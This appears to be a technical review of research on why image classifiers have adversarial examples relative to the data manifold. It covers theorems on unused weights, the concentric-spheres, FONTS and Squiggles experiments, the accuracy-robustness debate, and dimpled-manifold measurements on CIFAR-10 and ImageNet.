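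Adversarial training checks only balls of radius ε around the training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that *n* such balls cover at most a share of the tube that scales as

(2π / (*d* − *k*))^(*k*/2) · ε^*k* · *n* / vol(*M*),

where vol(*M*) is the *k*-dimensional volume of the manifold. The manifold may be curved, provided that its volume is finite and ε is small enough that the tube does not run into itself. For a fixed number of examples, the share goes to zero as the codimension grows. In the 100-dimensional example, a row of balls just dense enough to cover a stretch of the line fills at most 12.5% of the tube around it. For a flat 20-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, with training examples on a regular grid, the exact version of the bound gives about 10⁻²⁰.

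The theorem limits how much of the tube training checks, but a network could still classify the rest correctly, even if the rest is nearly all of the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can be right well beyond the balls. For two parallel flat sheets, one per class, a method that is reliable only inside the balls needs at least 2^(*k*/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbour to get the whole tube right, which is at least 1,024 times as many when *k* = 20.

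In the 100-dimensional example, moving an input in directions normal to the manifold adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training example, so its nearest neighbour stays the same. A nearest-neighbour classifier therefore ignores off-manifold changes entirely, even though the codimension is 99. High codimension provides many directions in which errors can occur, but whether they do depends on the learning method.

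Which change is smallest also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes that form concentric spheres. The boundary that is as far as possible from both in the L∞ norm comes very close to the inner sphere in the L2 norm, at a distance that shrinks as 1/√*d*, so no single boundary is best for both norms.

### Two-layer networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends the argument about unused weights to a simple neural network. Each of its *m* hidden units computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative (the ReLU function). The network adds these outputs with fixed weights of +1/√*m* or −1/√*m*. The data lie in a flat subspace with ℓ normal directions, and training adjusts only the first layer. As in the linear case, the parts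 of the first-layer weights at right angles to this subspace keep their random starting values.

With the usual starting values, they prove that the normal part of the network's gradient at a data point very probably has a length of at least

√( (*a*/*m*) · (ℓ/*d*) / 2 ),

where *a* is the number of hidden units active at that point. If half the units are active and nearly all directions are normal, this is about 0.5, however large *d* is. A steep gradient does not guarantee that a small attack exists, because the slope could level off before the boundary. A second theorem closes this gap. It constructs a normal change that flips the network's decision and whose length is at most a constant times

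|*N*(*x*)| · (*m*/*a*′) · √(*d*/ℓ),

where *N*(*x*) is the network's output and *a*′ counts the active units that favour the opposite class. For the training points with the weakest correct outputs, |*N*(*x*)| stays around log²(*d*) or less, because training effectively stops once it is that large. The length of a typical input grows as √*d*, so the attack becomes small by comparison. Its direction, apart from the sign, is the same for every input. This is also true of the 100-dimensional example, where the direction is always (1, 1, …, 1) or its opposite.

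The second theorem requires the number of normal directions, ℓ, to be at least 32(*m* − 1) log(*m*²*d*), which is far more than the number of hidden units, *m*. For 20-dimensional data in a 3,072-dimensional space, this allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call the requirement a limitation of their proof technique, and they observed the same behaviour in deeper networks, but the theorem does not apply to image classifiers of realistic size.

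The analysis suggests two remedies. One is to start with smaller weights. In the 100-dimensional example, if the 99 unused weights had started at 0.01 instead of 1, the boundary would be 1.99 away from *x* and only 1% of the shortest step's squared length would be off-manifold. The other is weight decay (L2 regularisation), which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the data counteracts this for the useful weights but not for the unused ones, which after *T* steps have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^*T*, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay.

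Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. The decision boundary moved farther from the data in the normal directions and in the full space, but its distance within the data subspace barely changed. The theory predicts this result if the off-manifold weakness comes from leftover starting weights. It also means that smaller starting weights would do little about realistic inputs that the model gets wrong.

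Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this weakness would disappear if training ran to convergence. The linear example shows how both sides can be right. The unused weights never change, but the first weight grows without limit, so the unused ones eventually become negligible by comparison. However, a partial repair takes 74 million steps, so longer training may be of little practical use. Haldar and colleagues accept that unfinished training contributes but do not think it is the main cause.

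In their own model, the data form several clusters, each with a random offset in the normal directions. These offsets help to tell the clusters apart, so even a fully trained network keeps weights in those directions. They prove that as the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions grows, the L∞ change sufficient for an off-manifold attack tends to zero. Their bound for on-manifold attacks does not shrink as that gap grows. For the L2 norm, their bounds for the two kinds of attack are comparable, and the on-manifold one may be smaller. So in this model, the case for leaving the manifold is strong when the attacker limits the largest change to any pixel (L∞), but not when the limit is on straight-line distance (L2).

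They tested the effect of dimension by adding a uniform grey border to images of handwritten digits. The border carries no information, yet networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. They also trained networks to distinguish photographs of dogs and churches at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels. The images' estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30 and accuracy at about 99%, but vulnerability to L∞ attacks rose with resolution. Tanay and Griffin saw no such effect with support vector machines. One likely reason is that a support vector machine's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so it has no leftover starting weights.

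### When low-variance directions carry information

Real images vary at least slightly in every direction, so no weight is strictly unused. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and the other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%. In the 100-dimensional example, suppose the last 99 coordinates contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Training now shrinks their weights, but about 40,000 times more slowly than it adjusts the first weight, because the speed depends on the square of each coordinate's size.

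*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the slow directions are needed to separate the classes. Its example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies little and separates the rest. The paper calls high-variance features "on-manifold" and low-variance ones "off-manifold". This departs from the usual meaning of "off-manifold", since real animals do differ in whether they have beaks.

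The theorems cover logistic regression and two-layer networks without ReLUs. The two classes overlap in the high-variance features but not in the low-variance ones. Standard gradient descent must take steps small enough for the high-variance features, so it learns the low-variance ones slowly. The number of steps needed for the low-variance weights grows with the square of the ratio between the two standard deviations. The loss falls quickly to a level set by the overlap, then much more slowly. A classifier can therefore reach a low loss and perfect accuracy while its boundary still passes very close to some of the data.

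If an undertrained classifier weights wings by 1 and beaks by only 0.6, a hummingbird with a wing score of −0.5 and a beak score of 1 gets a total of 0.1 in favour of "bird" and lies 0.09 from the boundary. With a beak weight of 10, it would lie 0.95 away. But about 74% of the squared length of the shortest step across the undertrained classifier's boundary is along wing length, the high-variance direction. Slow learning therefore explains why a small attack exists here, but not why it would leave the manifold. Many low-variance features together could instead account for most of the step, as the 99 extra weights do in the linear example.

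If unfinished training is the cause, longer or faster training should help. Haldar and colleagues trained networks for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and for 4,000 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy kept rising long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off, and rose faster with an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached about 60% against perturbations within the usual limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values, did not improve.

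The 60% figure is uncertain because Haldar and colleagues used one kind of attack, which follows the gradient of the loss. After very long training, that gradient can be almost zero, so the attack may fail even when a nearby adversarial example exists. Attacks that do not rely on the loss gradient would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Curved boundaries and curved manifolds

Linear theory also leaves out the curvature of the decision boundary. A step perpendicular to a linear classifier's weight vector never reaches its boundary. With ten classes, a linear classifier has nine boundaries between an image's class and the others, so a search for mutually perpendicular shortest paths to a boundary would find at most nine. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, ran such a search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found 50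 directions, with the distance to the boundary growing only slowly from one to the next. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The study did not separate tangent from normal directions, so its results show that attacks have many directions available, but not how many leave the manifold.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) covers curved manifolds and curved boundaries. It assigns each point on the manifold an "escape energy", the size of the smallest permitted change that reaches the boundary. In the 100-dimensional example, this is 0.2 at *x*. Huang separates where small escapes exist on the manifold from whether a particular attack can find them, so a failed attack does not prove that the boundary is far away. The theory takes the classifier as given and does not predict which boundary training will produce. Other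 proposals start from the shapes seen in trained networks. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), the boundary runs close to the image manifold. Salvatore and colleagues hypothesize that the inputs a network confidently assigns to a class fill almost every dimension of input space.

The argument about unused weights is hardest to extend to curved manifolds because it depends on the subspace that the data span, which can have many more dimensions than the manifold. A curve that bends through all 100 dimensions is still one-dimensional, but points along it can span the whole space, and then training can change every weight. The codimension is 99, as before, but no unused weights remain to explain an attack.

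Part of the argument still holds in a deeper, fully connected network. Each example changes the first layer's weights only by multiples of itself, so the parts of those weights at right angles to the data keep their initial values. How strongly they affect the decision depends on the later layers, which the theorems do not cover. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, apply the same weights to every patch of an image, so a weight that is unused in one place may be trained in another. Melamed and colleagues leave both kinds of network to future work. They also leave open the question of when a small attack exists at right angles to a curved manifold.

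## Experiments on data whose manifold is known

The theorems about unused weights do not cover deeper networks or curved manifolds, so researchers study these by training networks and attacking them. To check exactly whether a successful attack has left the data manifold, they need to generate the data themselves, because the generating formula determines which inputs can occur and usually their true labels.

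The main experiments on data with a known manifold use spheres, printed letters and drawn curves. Koulakis and Seibold (2026) argue in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that datasets with known geometry tend to be too simple, while researchers can only roughly estimate the geometry of realistic ones.

### Concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The two spheres are the data manifold, and a point's distance from the centre gives its true label. After training on 50 million random points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

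The researchers next searched for errors on the manifold. Their attack follows the gradient of the loss, but after each step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its true label cannot change. Attacks that began at random points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

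A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its hidden units square their inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid:

α₁*z*₁² + α₂*z*₂² + … + α₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² = 1,

where the *z*ᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients. A random point spreads its weight over all 500 directions, and the network labels it correctly as long as the coefficients are right on average. An attacker can instead shift the weight towards directions whose coefficients are too large. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. With an unlimited supply of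 new training points it learned all 500 correctly, and no adversarial examples remained.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model. If a model's accuracy on the inner sphere is *p*, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a given share of errors, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. But each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√*n*, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator. A cap containing 1% of the sphere starts just 0.10 above the equator. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Networks of three different designs came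 close to the limit, so on this dataset a model can only push its errors further away by making far fewer of them.

These results disprove the general claim that adversarial examples must leave the manifold. They are a poor guide to how often attacks on images stay on it, because the spheres have 499 tangent directions and one normal direction, whereas images have far fewer tangent directions than normal ones. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10 to 90 dimensions, their attack found no errors, although it may have missed some.

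### Letters from 1,000 fonts

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built FONTS, a dataset that looks more like ordinary images and has far more normal directions than tangent ones. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They made 112 versions of each letter in each typeface by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers describe the transformation, so each letter in each typeface traces out a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so an attack can follow gradients back through it to those six numbers.

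They attacked the same classifiers in two ways. The regular attack is the search that adversarial training uses, for a change δ to the pixels:

maximise over δ:  loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*),  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every pixel between 0 and 1.

The on-manifold attack looks for a change ζ to the code *z* that generated the image:

maximise over ζ:  loss(*f*(dec(*z* + ζ)), *y*),  with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

Here dec is the decoder, which turns codes into images. Both limits were 0.3, but one applied to pixel brightness and the other to the code, so they did not allow equal amounts of change.

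A large enough change to the code could turn the image into something that really deserves another label. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image *x̃* for which

*f*(*x̃*) ≠ *y*, but *p*(*y* | *x̃*) > *p*(*y′* | *x̃*) for every other label *y′*.

Here *p* is the true data distribution, so the original label must still be the most probable one after the attack. In practice, each attack stays within one class, so an altered A always comes from the generator for A. This would not satisfy the definition if a badly distorted A looked more like another letter.

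To measure how far the regular attacks had moved from the manifold, they searched for the closest image that the generator could produce from the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the whole change. They concluded that these attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles. However, a random change would also be almost entirely normal to the manifold (its tangent share here is about 0.09), so the measurement doesn't show that the attacks avoid tangent directions more than a random change would.

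Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold adversarial examples, but these were much harder to obtain. They look like slightly turned or stretched letters instead of letters covered in noise, and they usually change the pixels more.

The researchers then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. The on-manifold attack succeeded less often as test error fell. They argue that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", meaning performance on new data from the same source. Part of this is true by definition, since an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the source could have produced and the model gets wrong. But test error measures how common such images are, while the attack tests whether there is one near a given image. In the spheres experiment, a network that made no errors in 20 million tests still had errors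 close to typical points, so low test error doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail. The claim is more likely to hold for manifolds with few dimensions, such as that of FONTS.

The success rate of the regular attack barely changed as test error fell. For one type of network, it stayed near 100%. Real differences could be missed at a rate that close to the maximum, but Stutz and colleagues also compared the average size of the changes the attack made to CelebA portraits and reached the same conclusion. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples reduced test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images, but left regular robustness unchanged, which is further evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

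Regular adversarial training improved regular robustness but raised test error on FONTS with the same amount of data. With roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data, it matched the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the network needs the extra data because it has to learn to handle noise patterns as well as letters.

They repeated the experiments on EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA, using a separate generative model for each class to approximate the manifold. The main findings held, but less clearly where the generative models were poor. On Fashion-MNIST, the link between on-manifold robustness and test error was weaker, and training on the generated examples no longer helped much. Training on worst-case rotations, shifts and similar transformations restored the benefit. On CelebA, most of the supposedly on-manifold examples looked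 unrealistic, so those results are weak evidence about real faces.

### Squiggles with recomputed labels

Kindermans and Staats (2022) object in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that both earlier studies put the classes on separate manifolds. Real classes can meet, as when a handwritten 7 is indistinguishable from a 1. Each image in their dataset, Squiggles, is a drawing of a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A slight change to a curve that nearly touches itself can make it cross, so the true decision boundary runs through the manifold.

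In the version Kindermans and Staats studied most closely, a code of 1,200 numbers determines 100 points along the curve, and a program draws those points as a 60 by 60 image. To find the true label, another program joins the points with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. It can repeat this check after every change to the code, so an attack that makes the curve cross itself does not count as an error. They also estimated how difficult each image is by measuring how far its code must move before the recomputed label changes.

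A standard image network trained on 66 million curves, each shown only once, classified new curves with 98.75% accuracy. Its errors were mostly on difficult images. In 53% of the images it misclassified, the true label changed within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of ordinary test images.

Attacks on the code reduced accuracy to 94.8% at the most effective of nine sizes. Larger changes were less effective because they often produced a curve that was easier to classify. An attack on the pixels with an L2 norm of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The on-manifold errors tended to involve ambiguous curves, while the pixel attack succeeded on easy images as often as on hard ones.

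To estimate how many failures were due to leaving the manifold, Kindermans and Staats trained another network on images with random noise added to every pixel. They describe this as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. With the new network, the error rate under the same pixel attack fell from 87.14% to 7.16%, a 92% reduction, so they attribute 92% of the successful attacks to leaving the manifold. Most of the remaining errors were on images near the true decision boundary, and they call these errors "excusable".

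The 92% figure is the share of failures that training on noise removed. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the size of the attack, and training on it could make a network less sensitive to small changes for other reasons. Inflating the manifold also changes what "on-manifold" means. When Kindermans and Staats split the attacks on the noise-trained network into parts on and off the original manifold, the off-manifold part still produced most of the effect. This supports their view that leaving the manifold matters, but the exact share depends on how one defines the manifold.

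On-manifold errors are sometimes more common. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) uses computer-generated scenes, with the camera and lighting controlled in both the training images and the attacks. Starting from correctly classified images, the researchers found an error in over 71% of cases by moving the camera, with an average change in position of only 1.83%, and in 42% of cases by changing the lighting. Their search tries many variations instead of following gradients, which they consider inefficient when there are few numbers to vary. The attacks on FONTS and Squiggles did follow gradients, so they may have missed some on-manifold errors. The Squiggles network also had an unusual amount of data. With about 33,000 training images, its ordinary accuracy was only 89.35%.

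### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

On FONTS, more data improves accuracy without harming robustness, which contradicts an influential argument that the two goals can be incompatible. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals *y* with probability *p* (for example, 95%), and *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1.

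Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each one is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01 and gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it will then be wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the attack, but its accuracy is 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − *q* has a robust accuracy of at most

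*q* · *p* / (1 − *p*)

against this attacker. With *p* at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% robust, and more data cannot help.

Stutz and colleagues reply that this attacker changes the true label. In the example above, the weak features of a typical attacked input make the other class more than a million times as likely as the original, even if the strong feature keeps its original value. Under their definition, a model that switches to the other class is correct, so the input is not an adversarial example. They acknowledge that their objection depends on this definition.

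The disagreement is therefore about who or what decides the true label. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) make this choice explicit by judging each attack against a reference classifier. A change counts as adversarial only if the model and the reference gave the same label before it, and it alters the model's label but not the reference's. They prove that if the reference is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it always gives the most probable label under the data distribution, then the best model for accuracy and robustness combined is also Bayes-optimal, so the two goals don't conflict. If the reference is not Bayes-optimal, they can conflict.

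A person who could not see changes of 0.06 would be a reference of this second type. They would ignore the weak features and keep the original label, so accuracy and robustness would conflict again. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that real models may sometimes outperform people by using features that people do not respond to. Whether accuracy and robustness conflict for photographs depends partly on whether photographs contain such features, and the constructed dataset cannot show whether they do.

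Whether accuracy conflicts with robustness also depends on how far apart the classes are. Suggala and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears, even under the usual definition of robustness, if the best possible classifier never changes its answer within the attacker's range. They cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails this condition for changes larger than researchers normally allow, and say it is unclear whether it does for changes of the usual size. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, are more optimistic, citing experiments by Yang and colleagues in which images from different classes were further apart than the usual attacks could reach. They also analyse data in which a few hidden factors determine many features. If the features spread the hidden factors out enough compared with the size of the attack, the most accurate classifier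 becomes almost as robust as any classifier can be.

None of this guarantees that training will find a model that is both accurate and robust. For data confined to a flat manifold, Suggala and colleagues prove that ordinary training from random starting weights can produce a perfectly accurate classifier that small attacks fool at least 95% of the time. The cause is again the unused weights. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training images, particularly for handwritten digits, but reduced it on full datasets. The FONTS results are compatible with this, since adversarial training was also less accurate there with the same amount of data, though it caught up when it had more. On the dataset that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, extra data would not close the gap.

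### From toy data to photographs

The limit that Gilmer and colleagues proved for spheres does not carry over even to handwritten digits. They considered a hypothetical model that gets 1% of digits wrong, with all its errors at one end of the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance to an error would be 6.59. If the errors instead lay along a direction in which digits hardly vary, the average distance would fall to 0.084, even with only 0.01% of digits affected. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3. The spread of the digits therefore does not force errors to be as close as they are, and something about the network or its training must also contribute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

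Image size is another obstacle to training on noise. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their Squiggles images, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59%, and attacks on the code became even less effective, leaving accuracy at 98.62%. But for the network trained on noise, accuracy under pixel attacks of the same strength per pixel fell from 92.84% with the smaller images to 88.52% with the larger ones. Kindermans and Staats do not expect training on noise to keep working as images grow, because the space around the manifold grows so quickly. They had already used 66 million training images, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has, for a task with only two classes.

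Photographs also lack the exact labels and boundaries that make these experiments possible. Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet picture that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries, so it has no single true label that a program could recompute after a change. There is also no formula for which pixel patterns a photograph can contain, because lenses and image compression leave faint patterns of their own. Koulakis and Seibold have extended two simple image collections so that researchers can calculate the manifold's curvature almost exactly and test the methods they use to estimate it elsewhere. But those manifolds have only three or four dimensions, far fewer than the estimates for photographs.

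## Measurements on natural images, where the manifold must be approximated

Researchers have four main stand-ins for the manifold of natural photographs, and each can mislead in its own way.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and the flat space along those directions approximates the manifold. That space also contains images that no camera would normally produce, such as the average of any two of its pictures, which looks like a double exposure. Nearest-neighbour methods, such as that of Niazi and colleagues, follow a curved manifold better because they use only the images closest to a given one. But the nearest photograph is usually much further from that image than an adversarial example is.

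An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce images from short codes. The decoder's outputs form a surface with a known number of dimensions, and researchers can compute its tangent directions. But the code leaves out detail, so the original photograph usually lies off the surface. Other generative models can produce sharper images, but finding the code that reproduces a particular photograph is often hard, and a small change to a code can greatly alter many pixels.

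### The dimpled manifold model

The dimpled manifold model is a theory about where a trained network puts its decision boundary. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed it in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In a simplified picture, the data manifold is a sheet of paper floating at mid-height in a box, with clusters of red and blue training examples on it. The decision boundary is a second sheet that lies almost flat against the paper, rather than a set of vertical walls between the red and blue clusters. The network classifies everything above the boundary as red and everything below it as blue, so the boundary dips slightly below the paper under red examples and rises slightly above it over blue ones.

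Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces this shape in two phases. First, corrections to a badly placed boundary mostly move it towards the paper, so it soon lies close to the whole sheet. The dimples then form more slowly. They can stay shallow if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, which makes the training data easier to fit. Because of this steep slope, each image also has an adversarial example a short distance above or below it. The change to the image looks like noise because it is roughly at right angles to the direction of real images from the other class.

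They could watch both phases when a small network learned data on a line in two dimensions and on a flat sheet in three. For CIFAR-10, they measured only the average distance from the test images to the boundary. It fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but an average distance does not measure the boundary's shape. A boundary that tilts towards the data, as in Tanay and Griffin's theory, would also get closer.

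### Splitting an attack into two parts

To test the model on images, Shamir and colleagues split adversarial changes into a part along an approximate manifold and a part at right angles to it:

1. Encode the image *x* as *k* numbers, and decode them to get a reconstruction *x′*.
2. Nudge each of the *k* numbers in turn and record how the decoded image changes. These *k* changes span the approximate tangent space.
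3. Use an ordinary gradient attack to find a change δ that makes the classifier err on *x*.
4. Project δ onto the tangent space to get the on-manifold part. The remainder is the off-manifold part.

In one example, the attack made a classifier label a handwritten 8 as a 2. The on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the two loops of the 8, as a person might do to turn it into a 2. In another, the attack changed the label of a plane to "ship", and the on-manifold part coloured the grass blue like the sea. The off-manifold parts were hard to interpret. In the examples shown, the off-manifold part alone almost changed the decision, while the on-manifold part barely affected it. The on-manifold part alone would therefore give a sensible-looking explanation that omits nearly everything that changed the network's output.

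The table gives the averages. The "on-manifold share" is the length of the on-manifold part of the change divided by the length of the whole change. Shamir and colleagues report the inverse ratio, so the shares here are converted from their figures.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the code (*k*) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| On-manifold share of a random change | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
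| On-manifold share of the attack | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Effect of the on-manifold part, as a percentage of the whole attack's effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed when the attack must stay on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

Attacks that had to stay off the manifold needed only 1% to 3% more distance than unrestricted ones.

The last three rows mostly reflect the same fact: over such short distances a network is nearly linear, and the attack roughly follows its gradient. For a linear classifier, the on-manifold part's contribution to the effect is the square of its share of the length. Shares of 0.27, 0.18 and 0.18 therefore predict contributions of 7%, 3% and 3%, close to the measured values. An on-manifold attack should also have to travel farther by the inverse of each share, or about 3.7, 5.6 and 5.6 times as far, which is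 also close to the measurements.

On digits and ImageNet, the attacks were less off-manifold than a random change of the same length, and on CIFAR-10 they were only slightly more so. Shamir and colleagues suggest that digits are an exception because even a linear classifier can separate them well, but that would not explain ImageNet. The results support the claim that the smallest harmful change lies mostly off the manifold, but not the stronger claim that training makes networks especially sensitive in those directions, since a gradient pointing in a random direction would give similar numbers.

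The autoencoder is another weak point, because the photographs were further from its approximate manifold than from their adversarial examples. The average L2 distance from original to reconstruction was 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.76 for ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks needed only about 0.30 and 0.15. The mean squared errors given for the same autoencoders would imply smaller reconstruction distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the attack distances. Fine detail that the autoencoder could not reproduce counted as off-manifold, even if real photographs contain it.

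The on-manifold part may also look meaningful partly because of the decoder, which can only make picture-like changes. Even random noise might look structured after the same projection, so projecting noise as a control would show how much of the structure comes from the attack. The control matters most for CIFAR-10, because the autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, while the examples turn planes into birds and ships. The decoder's general tendency to produce picture-like changes is less likely to explain the 8 whose loops open in the right places to make a 2.

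### Attacks confined to an approximate manifold

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that attacks confined to the manifold work well, although they should do poorly if on-manifold changes have so little effect. One of their attacks changes the latent code of a generative model, as Stutz and colleagues did with typefaces. The other changes pixels, but only along the principal components of the image's class.

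They compared the generator attack with a standard pixel attack on networks trained in three ways. The table shows how many test images each network still classified correctly.

| Training | Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixel | 3.92% | 5.39% | 0.00% |
| Standard | Generator | 10.74% | 3.41% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks | Pixel | 95.51% | 50.18% | 38.88% |
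| On pixel attacks | Generator | 15.53% | 8.51% | 7.23% |
| On generator attacks | Pixel | 2.11% | 3.21% | 0.03% |
| On generator attacks | Generator | 96.78% | 26.66% | 27.53% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For standard networks, the table supports this only on CIFAR-10, where the gap is only two percentage points. The gap is much wider for networks trained on pixel attacks, but that training covered only one of the two kinds of attack. Training on generator attacks reverses the gap. The table clearly shows that resistance to one kind of attack gives little protection against the other.

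The two attacks also had different size limits. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, while the generator attack could change the code by up to 0.1, with no limit on how much the pixels changed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images can be far from the originals. Approximation error could also inflate the generator attack's success, because the attack starts from the generator's imitation of a photograph, which the network may already misclassify. Measuring accuracy on the unaltered imitations would separate these errors from the ones the attack causes. The attack also relies on the assumption that every image generated with the label "cat" shows a cat.

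The principal-component attack avoids some of these problems because it starts from the real photograph and keeps the change within an L2 limit. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions in which the images vary most, and to 22% with only the 500 in which they vary least. With all 3,072 directions, it fell to about 5%. For an adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for two sets of 1,000 directions. They conclude that the high-variance set reduced accuracy more, but the sentence with the figures assigns the lower accuracy to the other set.

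These results need not contradict the splitting experiment, because the two studies make different comparisons. Xiao and colleagues compare 500 directions with another 500, while on CIFAR-10 Shamir and colleagues compare 128 directions with the other 2,944. Off-manifold directions can make up most of an attack because there are so many of them, even if each one matters less than a typical on-manifold direction. The splitting experiment showed this pattern on digits, where on-manifold directions were only 2% of the total but accounted for 7% of the attack's squared length. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet and did not appear on CIFAR-10.

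Approximation error probably explains some of the remaining difference. Far fewer than 500 directions account for most of the variance in CIFAR-10, so a 500-dimensional space is larger than needed to capture most of it. Each class also has its own set of directions, which can span a space much larger than the curved manifold inside it. A change along the top 500 directions may therefore produce an image that would not occur as a photograph. The experiment shows that high-variance changes can fool a network, but not that the altered images are realistic.

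Xiao and colleagues' own theory agrees that unrestricted attacks go off the manifold. They analyse two classes with normally distributed data and a classifier that estimates each class's mean and variances. A change along a direction with variance λ raises the loss more when λ is small, so an attacker with a limited budget prefers low-variance directions. In a simplified version of adversarial training, the classifier learns variances that are larger than the true ones by a factor of

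½ + 1/(*L*λ) + √(¼ + 1/(*L*λ)),

where *L* gets smaller as the permitted change gets larger. When *L*λ is 100, the learned variance is only 2% too large, but when *L*λ is 2 it is 87% too large. Adversarial training thus prepares the classifier mainly for low-variance changes. Training on generator attacks enlarges the high-variance directions instead. Xiao and colleagues observed the same contrast in the attacked images of real networks, which fits the finding that neither kind of training protects against the other attack.

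### How large is the set of images a network calls "cat"?

Another approach is to start from the classifier and ask which images it would accept as members of a class. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class *c* as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

{ *x* in [0, 1]ᴰ : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9 }.

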